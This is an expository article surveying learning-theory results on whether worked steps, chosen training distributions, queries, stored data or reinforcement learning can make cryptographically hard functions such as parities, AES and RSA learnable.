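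The formula, which Servedio gives as the general guarantee for learning from examples, does not contain T. Longer reasoning takes more computing time to process but need not take more examples. The argument requires F to be finite, which it is for weighted sums of d bits because only about 2^(d²) of them behave differently. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) and *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) study how the length of the reasoning relates to the number of examples in more detail.

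Joshi and colleagues also used Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, to find a class of rules that covers every program. A Turing machine has a table with one entry for each combination of its S internal states and the three symbols it can read. The entry determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters. Each step of a trace reveals one entry, so the learner only has to copy the entries down as they appear.

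A machine with S states has (6S)^(3S) possible tables. For 100 states, the formula gives about 192,000 traces for 1% error and a 1% chance of failure. That number is the same whether the machine runs for a thousand steps or a billion.

### Why the hardness theorems survive

The hardness theorem concerns a learner that sees only inputs and outputs. The black box in its proof returns outputs without the steps that produced them, so a learner that needs those steps cannot run. If the box contains a truly random function, there is no short computation whose steps it could return.

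A trace gives the learner more information about the target function than the answer alone. In *CoT Information*, Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) worked out how much more. Suppose a wrong rule gives the right answer on 99% of inputs. A learner that sees only answers needs about 100 random examples to rule it out. If the rule's intermediate steps differ from the true ones on half of all inputs, two or three traces are usually enough.

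The measure is −log p, where p is the probability that a wrong rule matches both the steps and the answer on a random input. The wrong rule is the one with the highest p among those whose answers are wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. The number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the measure. In the example, showing the steps raises the measure from −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 to −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, so the learner needs about 1/70 as many examples.

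This reduces the data needed, but cryptographic functions are hard to learn because of the search required, even with plenty of data. Traces help with hard functions mainly by dividing one enormous search into many small ones.

### Taking the steps away again

A model that learns from worked steps can later learn to answer without writing them out. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained models on all the steps, then removed the steps one at a time as training continued, until the models gave the answer directly. Yuntian Deng and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 and used it on multiplication.

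Tsilivis and colleagues proved that it works for parities. Their network, a much simplified one-layer transformer, takes a weighted sum of the bits and applies the odd-even zigzag function described earlier. They built in the zigzag, so training only has to find which bits to add.

For the 25-of-50 parity, training would have 25 stages. In the first, the network learns to write all the running parities. Then the trainers delete the first running parity from the data and train the network to produce the second directly from the input. The network can already produce the first, so it only has to find one more position. Each later stage adds another position in the same way. At the end, the network sums exactly the 25 secret bits and gives the correct parity for every input in a single step. The number of examples per stage grows roughly as the cube of the input length, and the total computation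 is polynomial.

Gradient descent cannot learn a 25-bit parity from inputs and labels alone, but someone who tested only the finished network's answers might conclude that it can, because the network shows no sign of how it learned. Similarly, any model that answers a hard question immediately may have been trained on data that contained the worked steps.

Researchers trained an ordinary two-layer network to compute a parity on 12 of 25 bits, with 10% of the labels flipped. They gave it the running parities as additional inputs and replaced more and more of them with zeros as training went on. The network learned to compute the parity without them, while a network that never had them failed. This instance is small, with only 5.2 million possible subsets, but nobody knows an efficient algorithm for noisy parity. Training on a random mixture of all the stages also worked. Tsilivis and colleagues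 relate this to positive distribution shift, in which training on inputs drawn from a different distribution than the target inputs makes learning computationally easier.

They also trained transformers to sum as many as 25 numbers and give the remainder after dividing by n. The models failed when trained only on the final remainder, but succeeded when trained on the remainder after each addition. Gradually removing these intermediate steps often produced a model that gave the final remainder directly. Some single-layer models could do this, so a model does not need a separate layer for each step it no longer writes out. At a fixed number of parameters, wider networks did better than deeper ones.

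Models absorbed the steps less often when n was prime (11 or 13) than when it was 14, 15 or 16. The researchers tentatively suggest that a network can be smaller if it finds a remainder modulo 15 by combining the remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5, and that 11 and 13 allow no such shortcut.

On sequences whose totals were not typical of the training data, models that wrote out their steps remained accurate, but models that had learned to answer directly often failed. In the runs the paper shows in detail, accuracy on these sequences fell further as the models wrote fewer steps.

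Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the network has to learn to reduce a large sum all at once, and that random training sequences teach this poorly. This is plausible because the total of 25 random numbers from 0 to 6 is almost always between 45 and 105, so the training data contain almost no examples with a total of 140. A model that writes out its steps avoids this problem because it adds only two small numbers at a time. The problem does not arise in the parity theorem because the built-in zigzag is correct for every total.

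### Correct steps that do not help

The positive theorems assume that all the traces follow one method, but real collections mix many. MathInstruct, a dataset for training models in mathematics, combines 13 sets of worked solutions, some in ordinary language and some as computer programs. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* that such mixing can remove the whole benefit of worked steps, even if every trace is correct and the learner knows who wrote it.

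As a toy example, suppose a secret key turns each input into a number from 0 to 11, and the answer is 1 if that number is in 3–5 or 9–11. Anna checks whether the number is outside 0–2 and whether it is outside 6–8, and answers 1 if both are true. Boris checks whether the number is in 3–5 and whether it is in 9–11, and answers 1 if either is true. Both methods always give the right answer.

Anna's working always reads "yes, yes" when the answer is 1, and Boris's always reads "no, no" when the answer is 0. Suppose Anna contributes the examples with answer 1 and Boris those with answer 0. Each trace can then be worked out from the answer alone, so the traces add no information and learning is as hard as it was without them.

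The real proof uses the decryption function of Oded Regev's lattice-based cryptosystem. If the underlying lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can learn from the two-source collection to predict the answers much better than chance. The learner could train one model on each source and produce two worked solutions to a new problem. One of them would almost always be correct from start to finish, but the learner would have no efficient way to tell which.

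In another version, each source covers all kinds of inputs, but the traces are not labeled by source. When the answer is 1, exactly one of Boris's interval checks succeeds. If several people run the same checks in different orders, a reader sees a single "yes" in a random place, and a trace like that is again easy to fake from the answer alone. No polynomial number of traces from the unsorted mixture is enough to learn the function, even though a modest number from any one person would be. The proof requires the number of sources to increase with the size of the problem, if only slowly, but Joshi, Magen and colleagues conjecture that two would be enough.

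The difficulty disappears if the learner can ask for traces as it learns. The learner starts with a large set of inputs and answers, then works in rounds.

1. Choose a small batch of examples and request worked steps for it. One source must supply all the steps in the batch, though the next batch may come from a different source.
2. Fit a rule to these traces. It only has to be right about three-quarters of the time.
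3. Give more weight to the examples it got wrong, so that they are more likely to appear in the next batch.

After enough rounds of this standard technique, called boosting, a weighted vote of all the rules reaches any desired accuracy. The number of rounds needed grows only a little faster than the logarithm of 1/ε, and the size of each batch does not depend on ε. The trick with Anna and Boris no longer works, because a batch can contain inputs with both answers and one person has to explain them all.

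These hardness results depend on sources that divide the work in the least helpful way possible, and nothing suggests that people who write mathematics solutions do so. Joshi, Magen and colleagues acknowledge that critics often make this complaint about worst-case theorems. The theorems do show that checking that each worked solution is correct does not guarantee that the collection is useful. AI developers already filter their data for consistent style as well as correctness, and the theorems offer one possible reason why that helps.

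### Who can write the steps?

Whoever produces a trace must already be able to compute the function. This is no obstacle for long division, which millions of people can do. It is also no obstacle for AES when the key is part of the input, because anyone can use the published standard to generate as many traces as they like, and a model could learn to carry out the cipher from them.

For AES under a hidden key, only someone who holds the key can write the traces, and a single trace would reveal the key. In the 128-bit version, the cipher's first operation flips each bit of the block where the key has a 1. Anyone who sees the block before and after this operation can compare the two and read off all 128 bits of the key, without any training. Attackers who measure a chip's power consumption while it encrypts are looking for much the same intermediate values.

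Chain-of-thought supervision makes a pseudorandom function learnable only by revealing the secret that made it hard to learn. A forecaster who hears that worked steps "overcome cryptographic hardness" should ask where the steps would come from.

A developer can run a one-way function forwards to produce unlimited questions and answers for inverting it, but writing the steps backwards can leave out information the model needs to follow them. In the earlier RSA example with N = 55, the forward record is 7, 343, 13, so the reversed trace is 13, 343, 7. The second step is easy, since 7 is the ordinary cube root of 343. But the first step, from 13 to 343, requires adding 55 exactly six times, and nothing earlier in the trace indicates that number. With a 600-digit modulus, the number of times to add it would typically have about 1,200 digits.

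The backwards trace therefore puts all the difficulty of breaking the cipher into one step. That step fails the condition in the theorem of Joshi, Vardi and colleagues that each token must follow from the earlier ones by a rule that is easy to fit. A cleverer format would not help if the developer produces the traces without knowing the secret, because producing the traces and training on them together still make up one algorithm, and no efficient algorithm inverts a one-way function.

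The situation is different when someone already knows an efficient attack. The algebraic attack on linear congruential generators, for example, fits on a few lines. Transformers trained on raw sequences did not find it, but a model trained on the written algebra could use it directly. The model could also apply it to generators that whoever wrote the steps had never seen, because it is limited by the method that person knows, not by the answers that person has worked out. Worked steps can therefore pass cryptanalysts' existing knowledge on to a model, but to go beyond that knowledge, the model must find steps that nobody has shown it.

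A method that is easy to learn may still take too many steps to be useful. An exhaustive search for an AES key tries a key, compares the result, and moves on to the next. A model could learn that rule perfectly from a few short examples, but to recover a 128-bit key with it, the model would have to write out about 2^127 attempts on average.

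## Can the choice of training examples remove the hardness?

Worked steps make a function easier to learn by adding intermediate values to the labels. A developer can also leave the labels as they are and change only which inputs are used for training. For some functions, this turns a learning problem with no known efficient algorithm into an easy one.

Suppose each input has 50 bits, and its label is the parity of the bits in 25 secret positions. In a uniformly random input, about half the bits are 1s, and the label depends on all 25 secret positions at once. If each bit is instead 1 only 2% of the time, an input contains one 1 on average, and about 37% of inputs contain exactly one. The label of such an input is 1 if that 1 is in a secret position and 0 otherwise, so the example reveals whether that position is secret. About 1,100 random examples drawn this way are enough to settle all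 50 positions with 99% probability.

### What gradient descent can see

Gradient descent responds to correlations between individual bits and the label, though it does not pick out the inputs with a single 1. We can calculate these correlations by writing each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. The label is then the product of the 25 secret bits, and each bit averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. For independent bits, the average of a product is the product of the averages.

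The correlation between a bit and the label is the average of their product. A secret bit appears twice in this product, once on its own and once in the label, so it cancels and leaves the other 24 secret bits. Its correlation is 0.96^24, or about 0.375. A bit outside the secret set adds a 26th factor, so its correlation is 0.96^26, or about 0.346. With uniform inputs, each bit averages 0, so both correlations are 0 and can't be used to tell whether a bit is secret.

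The gap between 0.375 and 0.346 is small but easy to measure. An average over m examples has a typical error of about 0.93/√m. With 50,000 examples the error is about 0.004, so the averages for all 50 bits fall on the correct side of the midpoint with 99% probability.

Label noise does little harm to the method. If noise flips 10% of the labels, both correlations shrink to 80% of their original size, and the method needs about 80,000 examples. By contrast, there is no known efficient algorithm for learning noisy parities on uniform inputs.

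However, the bias has to be strong. With 25 secret bits, the gap is widest when the average bit value is about 0.961. If the average were 0.5, the gap would be about 4 × 10^−8, and measuring it would take more than 10^16 examples.

### Positive distribution shift

*Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in general and calls it positive distribution shift. In its setting, the training inputs and the target inputs have different distributions, but the same function labels both. Researchers usually treat such a mismatch as a nuisance, as when a pedestrian detector for New York has to learn from Californian images. Medvedev and colleagues argue that much of the progress in machine learning now comes from finding better training distributions, not better training algorithms.

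Their definitions differ in what the developer may know when choosing the training distribution. The most generous definition lets the distribution depend on the target function. The strict one lets it depend only on the concept class and the target distribution, so a single training distribution has to work for every function in the class. A randomised version of the strict definition lets the developer choose the training distribution at random, still without knowing the target function.

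Noisy parities are learnable under the strict definition. Half the training inputs are uniform. The other half have biased bits with an average value of 1 − 2/d, where d is the number of bits, which for 50 bits is 0.96. The algorithm measures each bit's correlation with the label and splits the bits into a high group and a low group. With noise rate η and tolerated error ε, the number of examples it needs grows as

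d² × log(2d/ε) / (1 − 2η)².

This bias works for secret sets of any size. Even if the secret set contains all 50 bits, each bit's correlation on the biased inputs is 0.96^49, or about 0.135. Because the algorithm finds the exact subset, it predicts correctly on every target distribution.

The uniform half of the data contributes nothing to these correlations, so including it halves them and roughly quadruples the number of examples the algorithm needs. A neural network still needs the uniform half because, unlike the algorithm, it isn't designed on the assumption that the target is a parity. 99.9% of uniform 50-bit inputs contain fifteen or more 1s, but only about 4 in 10^14 biased inputs do. A network trained only on biased inputs can therefore fit them perfectly and still be wrong about typical uniform inputs.

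Medvedev and colleagues tested this on parities of 25 bits out of 50, with noise rates of 0%, 2% and 5%. They trained an ordinary network with 1,024 hidden units for a million steps, using 64 fresh examples at each step. The network became accurate on uniform inputs only when it was trained on a half-biased, half-uniform mixture, and not when it was trained on either kind of input alone. They also proved that gradient descent succeeds, but the proof covers a simplified form that trains one layer at a time and uses settings that depend on the number of secret bits, so the evidence for standard training is experimental.

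The approach also works for functions that depend in an arbitrary way on k unknown bits. The work required then grows as 2^k, which is unavoidable because such a function has 2^k separate values to learn.

*Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more ordinary way that a mismatch between training and target data can also help. Suppose 90% of test questions are of one type and 10% are of another, learning one type doesn't help with the other, and the error on each type is inversely proportional to its number of training examples. The best training split is then 75 to 25, which cuts the total error by a fifth compared with a 90 to 10 split. This kind of mismatch reduces the data needed for a problem that was already tractable, whereas biased inputs make an otherwise unlearnable parity learnable.

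### Does the order matter?

Curriculum learning means training a model on easy examples before hard ones. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, trained networks on biased inputs first and uniform inputs afterwards. In one experiment, the target was the parity of 20 out of 100 input bits, and there are about 5 × 10^20 ways to choose those 20 bits. The error on uniform inputs stayed at 50% throughout the first stage, then fell quickly once training switched to uniform inputs. The network learned the parity in 16,000 passes of training, while one trained only on uniform inputs was still at chance after 25,000.

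They also proved that learning with such a curriculum takes polynomial time. With a standard loss function, the bound is about d^19 operations, which for 100 bits is 10^38, far more than testing every subset would take. The theorem shows how the running time grows with the number of bits, but the experiment is better evidence that the method is practical.

These results compare a curriculum with training on uniform inputs alone, so they don't separate the effect of the order from that of the biased examples. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) tests the effect of order alone by giving two networks the same mixed dataset, shuffled for one and sorted for the other so that biased inputs come first. Sorting requires counting the 1s in each input but no knowledge of the target, and it took less than a second for ten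 million inputs.

Sorting helped when biased inputs were rare. For parities on a fixed number of bits (at least six), Abbe and colleagues proved that if fewer than about one input in d^4 is biased, gradient descent with added noise needs roughly d steps on sorted data and at least about d² on shuffled data. In experiments with 5 secret bits out of 100, shuffled training took more steps as biased inputs became rarer, while sorted training took the same number. When half the inputs were biased, sorting made training slower.

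The correlation calculation suggests that sorting helps because it concentrates the useful examples, which are already concentrated enough in a half-and-half mixture. If only 1% of inputs are biased, shuffling shrinks the gap in correlations by a factor of 100. For the 25-bit parity, a learner that averages over the whole dataset then needs nearly 600 million examples. A learner that first picks out the biased inputs needs 50,000 of them, which requires collecting about 5 million examples in total.

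A result about transformers supports this reading. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies questions that require a chain of k lookups, some in tables supplied with the question and some in hidden tables that the model has to learn. For example, a question might include the facts that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and ask when John plays. To answer, the model must already have learned that a quarterback plays football.

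If the training data contain only chains of the full k steps, any statistical query algorithm needs a number of queries or examples that grows exponentially with k. Wang and colleagues proved that adding chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps makes the task learnable by gradient descent in polynomial time, whether the chains are presented in order of difficulty or all mixed together. The shorter chains help because a model that can do 4 steps only has to join two such chains to do 8.

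So the presence of easy examples seems to matter most, as Medvedev and colleagues also argue, and the order of examples saves computation when easy ones are scarce. The same pattern appeared when the generator models got past their stall with a 1% share of sequences that had a smaller modulus, and when a network learned to do without worked steps from a random mixture of longer and shorter traces.

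Easy examples help only if the rule behind them also governs the hard ones. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed functions for which it doesn't, such as one whose label is the parity of one secret set of bits when fewer than a quarter of the input bits are 1s, and the parity of a completely different set otherwise. Inputs strongly biased toward 0s reveal the first set, but the labels of nearly all uniform inputs depend on the second. For any curriculum with a fixed number of stages, they proved that gradient descent fails to learn some function of this kind. They conjecture that changing the bias gradually would work, since the network would eventually see inputs just past the threshold that are still biased enough to reveal the second set. Abbe and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem in experiments. When the target was the sum of a 5-bit parity and a separate 6-bit one, starting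 with biased inputs helped the network find only the 5-bit part.

### Inputs that contain the answer

Medvedev and colleagues proved that every function a small circuit can compute is efficiently learnable under the most generous definition, which lets the training distribution depend on the target function. This seems to include ciphers under a hidden key, but the proof works by hiding a description of the circuit in the inputs.

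The trick can transmit a 128-bit key. Whoever chooses the training data picks 128 inputs, one for each bit of the key. Each input makes up 3/640 of the data if its bit is 1 and 2/640 if its bit is 0, and some other input fills the rest. A learner that knows the scheme can ignore the labels and count how often each of the 128 inputs appears. After about 110,000 examples, it can recover the whole key from these counts with 99% probability.

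Medvedev and colleagues call this cheating. Whoever sets the frequencies must already know the key, and they designed the highly artificial network in the proof to carry out the decoding. They leave open whether every small circuit has some training distribution from which an ordinary network, trained in the ordinary way, would learn it.

Training data can also leak the secret more subtly. Gradient descent can learn a parity if the secret bits all match in half of the training inputs and the data is otherwise uniformly random. Any two secret bits then agree 75% of the time, while other pairs agree 50% of the time. Learning from such data looks more like real learning than reading a coded message does, but anyone could identify the secret bits from the inputs alone. When someone reports that well-chosen data made a cryptographic function learnable, it is worth checking whether whoever chose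 the data knew the secret.

### Learners that choose their own questions

A developer who does not know the target cannot choose inputs that encode it. At most, the developer could obtain the label of any input they choose. Learning theorists call a request for such a label a membership query, and Servedio notes that Valiant's original paper already considered these queries.

Queries make parities trivial to learn. The learner asks for the label of the all-zero input, then for the labels of the 50 inputs that contain a single 1. If labels are noisy, then for each bit it can compare the labels of many pairs of inputs that differ only in that bit and take a majority vote. The learner doesn't need to choose the inputs if each differs from the previous one in a single random position, as readings from a slowly changing system might.

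Queries are at least as powerful as any training distribution chosen without knowledge of the target, because a learner with queries can draw inputs from that distribution and ask for their labels. Functions that remain hard to learn with queries are therefore hard under every such distribution. Conversely, if a learner can write down all its queries in advance, a developer can train on random draws from that list, and about m × log m draws will cover a list of m queries.

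| Functions | From ordinary random examples | With chosen inputs, target unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy parities | No efficient method known | Learnable, including by standard network training in experiments |
| Shallow decision trees (depth about log d) | No efficient method known | Learnable by a special algorithm; gradient descent untested |
| Finite automata | Hard if RSA is secure | Learnable if each query may depend on earlier answers |
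| Boolean formulae and threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers | Hard if RSA is secure | Hard if factoring is hard |

Finite automata show that the right choice of inputs can sometimes remove hardness that comes from cryptography. Kearns and Valiant's proof that automata are hard to learn relies on inputs that look like encrypted messages. A learner that can make queries can also submit strings that no honest sender would produce, and use the answers to work out how the automaton's internal states are connected.

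### Why general circuits stay hard

The last row of the table is based on Kharitonov's *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-specific Learning* (1993). Pseudorandom functions were already known to be hard to learn even with queries, because their definition lets the attacker choose inputs. Kharitonov showed that much simpler functions are also hard to learn with queries, and that their hardness does not depend on unusual inputs like the lists of repeated squares in Kearns and Valiant's RSA problem.

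His functions use the repeated-squaring generator described earlier, with a secret modulus N and a secret seed. Repeating the first L bits of its output endlessly gives a sequence. The input to the function is a position in this sequence, and the label is the bit at that position. A threshold circuit with a fixed number of layers can find any bit of the sequence if some numbers are computed in advance and built into the circuit.

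Suppose a learner queries at most a million labels and then predicts the labels of new examples with 51% accuracy. Let L be 2^30, or about a billion.

1. Take a string of 2^30 bits that came either from the generator or from coin flips.
2. Run the learner and answer all its queries by looking up bits in the string.
3. Have it predict the bit at a random position, and compare the prediction with the string.

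If the bits are coin flips, the learner has less than a 0.1% chance of having seen the bit at the random position, and otherwise it can only guess, so its accuracy is at most 50.05%. If the bits came from the generator, its accuracy is 51%. This difference distinguishes the generator's output from random bits, and earlier theorems show how to turn any efficient method of doing that into an efficient method of factoring N.

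The length L must be much larger than the number of labels the learner can read, since a learner with enough time could memorise all L bits. The class contains functions for longer and longer strings, so every efficient learner fails on some of these functions. Kharitonov used repeating strings because the generator's security proof covers only an unbroken stretch of output, not scattered bits from positions extremely far apart.

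He then extended the result from uniform inputs to every target distribution with enough variety, measured by Rényi entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability that two independent draws give the same input. For 1,000 equally likely inputs, the entropy is about 10 bits, and a learner can memorise the labels. But if factoring is hard even for attackers with specially prepared circuits, then once the entropy grows faster than the logarithm of the input length, no efficient learner with queries can do noticeably better than guessing on all Boolean formulae. Switching to more natural inputs therefore does not make the whole class learnable.

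*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) extends this kind of hardness to modern neural networks. If shallow circuits can compute pseudorandom functions, no efficient algorithm can learn all networks of a certain fixed depth, even if it can choose which inputs to see labeled and its test inputs are drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

Choosing the inputs is a familiar way to attack a cipher such as AES, and designers assume that attackers can do it. If the cipher is secure, choosing inputs that are mostly zeros, as in the parity example, doesn't help. Changing one bit of a parity's input flips the label only if that bit is one of the secret bits, but changing one bit of a cipher's input should change the output as unpredictably as coin flips would.

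### Data as stored computation

A dataset contains labels as well as inputs, and the labels may come from a computation that the learner could never carry out. In that case, training data can make a hard function easy without revealing any steps of the computation.

Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2020), in *Power of data in quantum machine learning*, give an example from physics. The input is a list of p numbers that sets the starting state of a quantum system, and the label is the average result of a measurement after the system has evolved. Ordinary computers are believed to be unable to calculate this efficiently in general. But the label always has the form

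f(x) = the sum over all k and l of B_kl × x_k × x_l,

with p² fixed coefficients B_kl. For 10 input numbers there are 100 coefficients. Calculating them from the laws of physics may be infeasible, but estimating them from labelled examples is a routine fitting problem, and the number of examples needed for an average error of ε grows as p²/ε². The quantum system did the difficult part when it produced the labels.

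A more extreme example from the same paper needs only one label. Suppose each input length n has its own bit, such as whether the nth program on some list ever stops, and no program can compute that bit for every n. The label is the parity of all the input bits, flipped if the bit for that length is 1. No algorithm can compute this function without data, but a learner with one labelled example of length n can work out whether the flip applies and then label every other input of that length correctly.

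Huang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could collect that dataset. But experiments and long computations do produce labels that a learner could not feasibly compute. Huang and colleagues add that labels from an efficient classical process give no such advantage, because the learner could have generated them itself. For the same reason, unlimited self-made examples do not help to invert a one-way function.

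Computation done before a random key is drawn can't be tailored to that key, so it can help only in ways that apply to keys in general. For the old Data Encryption Standard, someone could in principle encrypt the all-zero block under each of the 2^56 keys and store the results in a table of about an exabyte. Anyone with that table could find almost any new key by looking up the all-zero block's encryption under it. For a 128-bit key, the table would need 3.4 × 10^38 entries, and any table that fits on Earth would cover a negligible share of them.

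Stored data could also contain a better shortcut than a table. Huang and colleagues proved that if a learner can solve a problem efficiently with the help of labelled data, then a small circuit with the useful information from that data built in can solve it too. The definition of a pseudorandom function already requires it to resist attacks by such circuits.

Data produced after someone draws the key can depend on it. For example, partial results from someone else's search for that key would be useful, but that person would already have done most of the work.

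Quantum computers do not change this for RSA. A large enough one could factor a new key's modulus directly, but its factorizations of other numbers would add nothing as training data, because anyone can already generate numbers with known factors by multiplying primes.

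## Can a model find the steps without being shown them?

Often nobody can supply worked steps, but a computer can check the final answer. Reinforcement learning uses these checks. The model attempts each question several times, writing its own steps. A checker scores only the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers train reasoning models this way on mathematics and programming problems.

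The hardness theorems still apply when a model is trained by reinforcement learning on final answers. Anyone with labelled examples can compute the reward by comparing the model's answer with the label, so this kind of training is one more algorithm that learns from labelled examples. If no efficient algorithm can learn a pseudorandom function from such examples, reinforcement learning can't either. For a yes-or-no question, the reward contains the same information as the label, since "wrong" means that the other answer is right, but for longer answers it usually contains less.

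Reinforcement learning cannot efficiently invert a one-way function either, even though a developer can check a proposed key by encrypting a block with it. Other functions have no cryptographic protection, but gradient descent still cannot learn them from answers alone. Reinforcement learning might find the steps for these, depending on how much information the reward gives about a partly correct solution.

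### When almost right scores no better than wrong

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) analyses a model that goes through the input bit by bit and decides each time whether to include the bit in a running parity. In the earlier example, the parity of 25 secret positions out of 50, a subset with even one mistake scores no better than chance, so a correct decision about one bit helps only if the other 49 decisions are correct too.

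They measure the usefulness of a choice by its task-advantage ratio, which is the chance of a right final answer if the model makes that choice, divided by the chance if it doesn't. Training makes a choice more likely if its ratio is above 1. For a model that starts by deciding at random, the ratio for a correct decision is 1 + 1/2^49, so the decision raises the chance of success from one half by about 9 × 10^−16. Seeing this difference in the average reward would take something like 10^30 attempts. Trying every subset on a few dozen examples means testing at most 2^50 subsets, or about 10^15, so blind reinforcement learning is even slower than exhaustive search. (Gaussian elimination would find the subset at once, but nothing in the reward points towards that method.)

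Barzilai and colleagues contrast this with tasks in which every mistake lowers the chance of success. If each wrong step halves that chance, a correct step has a ratio of at least 2, however many steps there are. The number of training rounds then grows only as the square of the number of steps. They think ordinary reasoning problems are closer to this case than to parities.

Training can fail even on an easy task if the model starts out badly. In one example, the model sees a 1 or a 2, with equal probability, and writes two digits. The checker always accepts "1, 1", and accepts "2, 2" only if the model saw a 1. Suppose the model writes 1 with probability p at each step. An attempt that begins with 1 succeeds with probability p, and one that begins with 2 succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Beginning with 1 is therefore more likely to succeed only if p is above 1/3. If p starts below 1/3,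 the model learns to write "2, 2" every time, and its success rate stays at 50%.

### Short cases and self-made ladders

Short versions of a problem can provide the training signal that long ones lack. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a puzzle with two chains of n points each. The model gets all the links in jumbled order and a starting point, and must name the end of the chain that the starting point is on. It can write down points along the way, but it is rewarded only for its final answer.

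A model with a slight bias towards moving forwards often reaches the end if it starts nearby, and strengthening that bias improves its score. If it starts far away, it almost always moves onto the other chain before it finishes, and is then equally likely to stop at either end. Its score is therefore close to chance, and a slightly stronger bias hardly changes it.

Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer transformer learns the step-by-step method in time proportional to n² if a fixed share of its training cases are short. The model can then solve cases longer than any it was trained on. If every training case is longer than some fixed fraction of n, the model stays practically unchanged for an exponentially long time.

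They saw the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small public language model, to solve systems of equations and tested it on problems at difficulty level 15.

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training on very easy problems alone also failed, so the ladder needs upper rungs as well.

The gaps in difficulty between training tasks also matter. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a transformer that can already perform single operations and has to learn to carry out long sequences of them. Beyond a critical length, the gradient from the final reward is exponentially small. Training on a mixture of lengths overcomes this, because a model that masters one length begins to succeed at the next. Progress is steady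 if each length is a small multiple of the one before, but if the gaps are large, training stalls for a long time before each jump. The model learns the easier lengths first without anyone having to schedule them.

Models can also write their own practice problems, but so far the gains have been limited. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) used a teacher model to write 1,012 programming problems in easy, medium and hard versions, and found that including the easier versions helped only modestly. In *Tool-R0* (2026), one model invents tasks and another learns to solve them, with no outside data. Weaker models often stopped improving after a few rounds, near the limit of what they could already do, while stronger ones improved for longer.

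A model can learn the chain puzzle from short cases because long cases need only more of the same steps. AES also has easier versions, which anyone can make by removing rounds, but repeating an attack on three rounds doesn't produce an attack on ten. Having a model invent practice problems doesn't help either, because neither the model that sets them nor the model that solves them has the hidden key.

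### How likely must the right steps be?

If a model never reaches a right answer, training has nothing to reinforce. A common method subtracts the average score for a question from the score of each attempt at it. If every attempt fails, all the differences are zero, and the question contributes nothing to the reward signal, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

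*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four methods on a path-finding puzzle that the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) never solved, and all four failed. Two of them score intermediate steps by completing the solution many times from each one, which gives no information if no completion succeeds. All four worked on a smaller version of the puzzle, which the base model solved about 20% of the time.

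Theorists call the relevant property of the base model its coverage. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient,

C = the largest value of π*(y|x) / π_base(y|x),

where π*(y|x) is the probability that the ideal trained model gives answer y to question x, and π_base(y|x) is the base model's probability. C is roughly the number of answers one has to draw from the base model before a good one turns up. The learner in their setting can draw answers from the model and ask for their scores, and training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features.

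They proved that every algorithm in this setting must draw at least about C answers in the worst case, unless a strong penalty for departing from the base model makes the goal less ambitious. The number of answers that need scoring can be far smaller, so computation, not feedback, is again the obstacle. They also gave an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in C, so good coverage is sufficient as well as necessary here.

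Coverage falls quickly as solutions get longer. If a solution has 100 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time, about 1 attempt in 38,000 is entirely correct. If it gets each step right half the time, about 1 in 10^30 is. A few very hard questions can also account for most of the attempts needed. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) expresses coverage as the average, over all questions, of 1 divided by the base model's chance of a right answer. If that chance is 50% on nine questions and one in a million on a tenth, the average is about 100,000.

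*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a simplified version of the training methods developers use. If the base model gives the right answer with probability α, the number of scored attempts needed to make the model reliable grows as 1/α. If the base model does no better than random guessing, that number can be exponential in the length of the answer.

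They also proved that scoring each token as the model writes it removes this exponential growth. Password checking shows why. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters. But suppose a badly written checker compares the letters in order and stops at the first wrong one. It takes slightly longer when more letters are right before the first mistake, so an attacker who can measure the delay can find the letters one at a time, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 attempts. A well-made checker takes the same time for every wrong password, and a well-made cipher gives no sign that part of a guessed key is right.

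### Rare worked answers

The right steps can be enough even if the base model produces them fairly rarely. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to compute the parity of all the input bits. There is no secret subset of bits to find, but this target is still very hard for such networks to learn from answers alone. In one experiment with 50 bits, a quarter of the training answers included all the running parities and the rest gave only the final parity.

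After about 10 million examples, the model's most likely answer was still no more accurate than a coin flip. But when the researchers sampled its answers at random, it wrote out correct running parities about a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise, so it had already learned the method. Reinforcement learning then quickly raised its accuracy to 100%.

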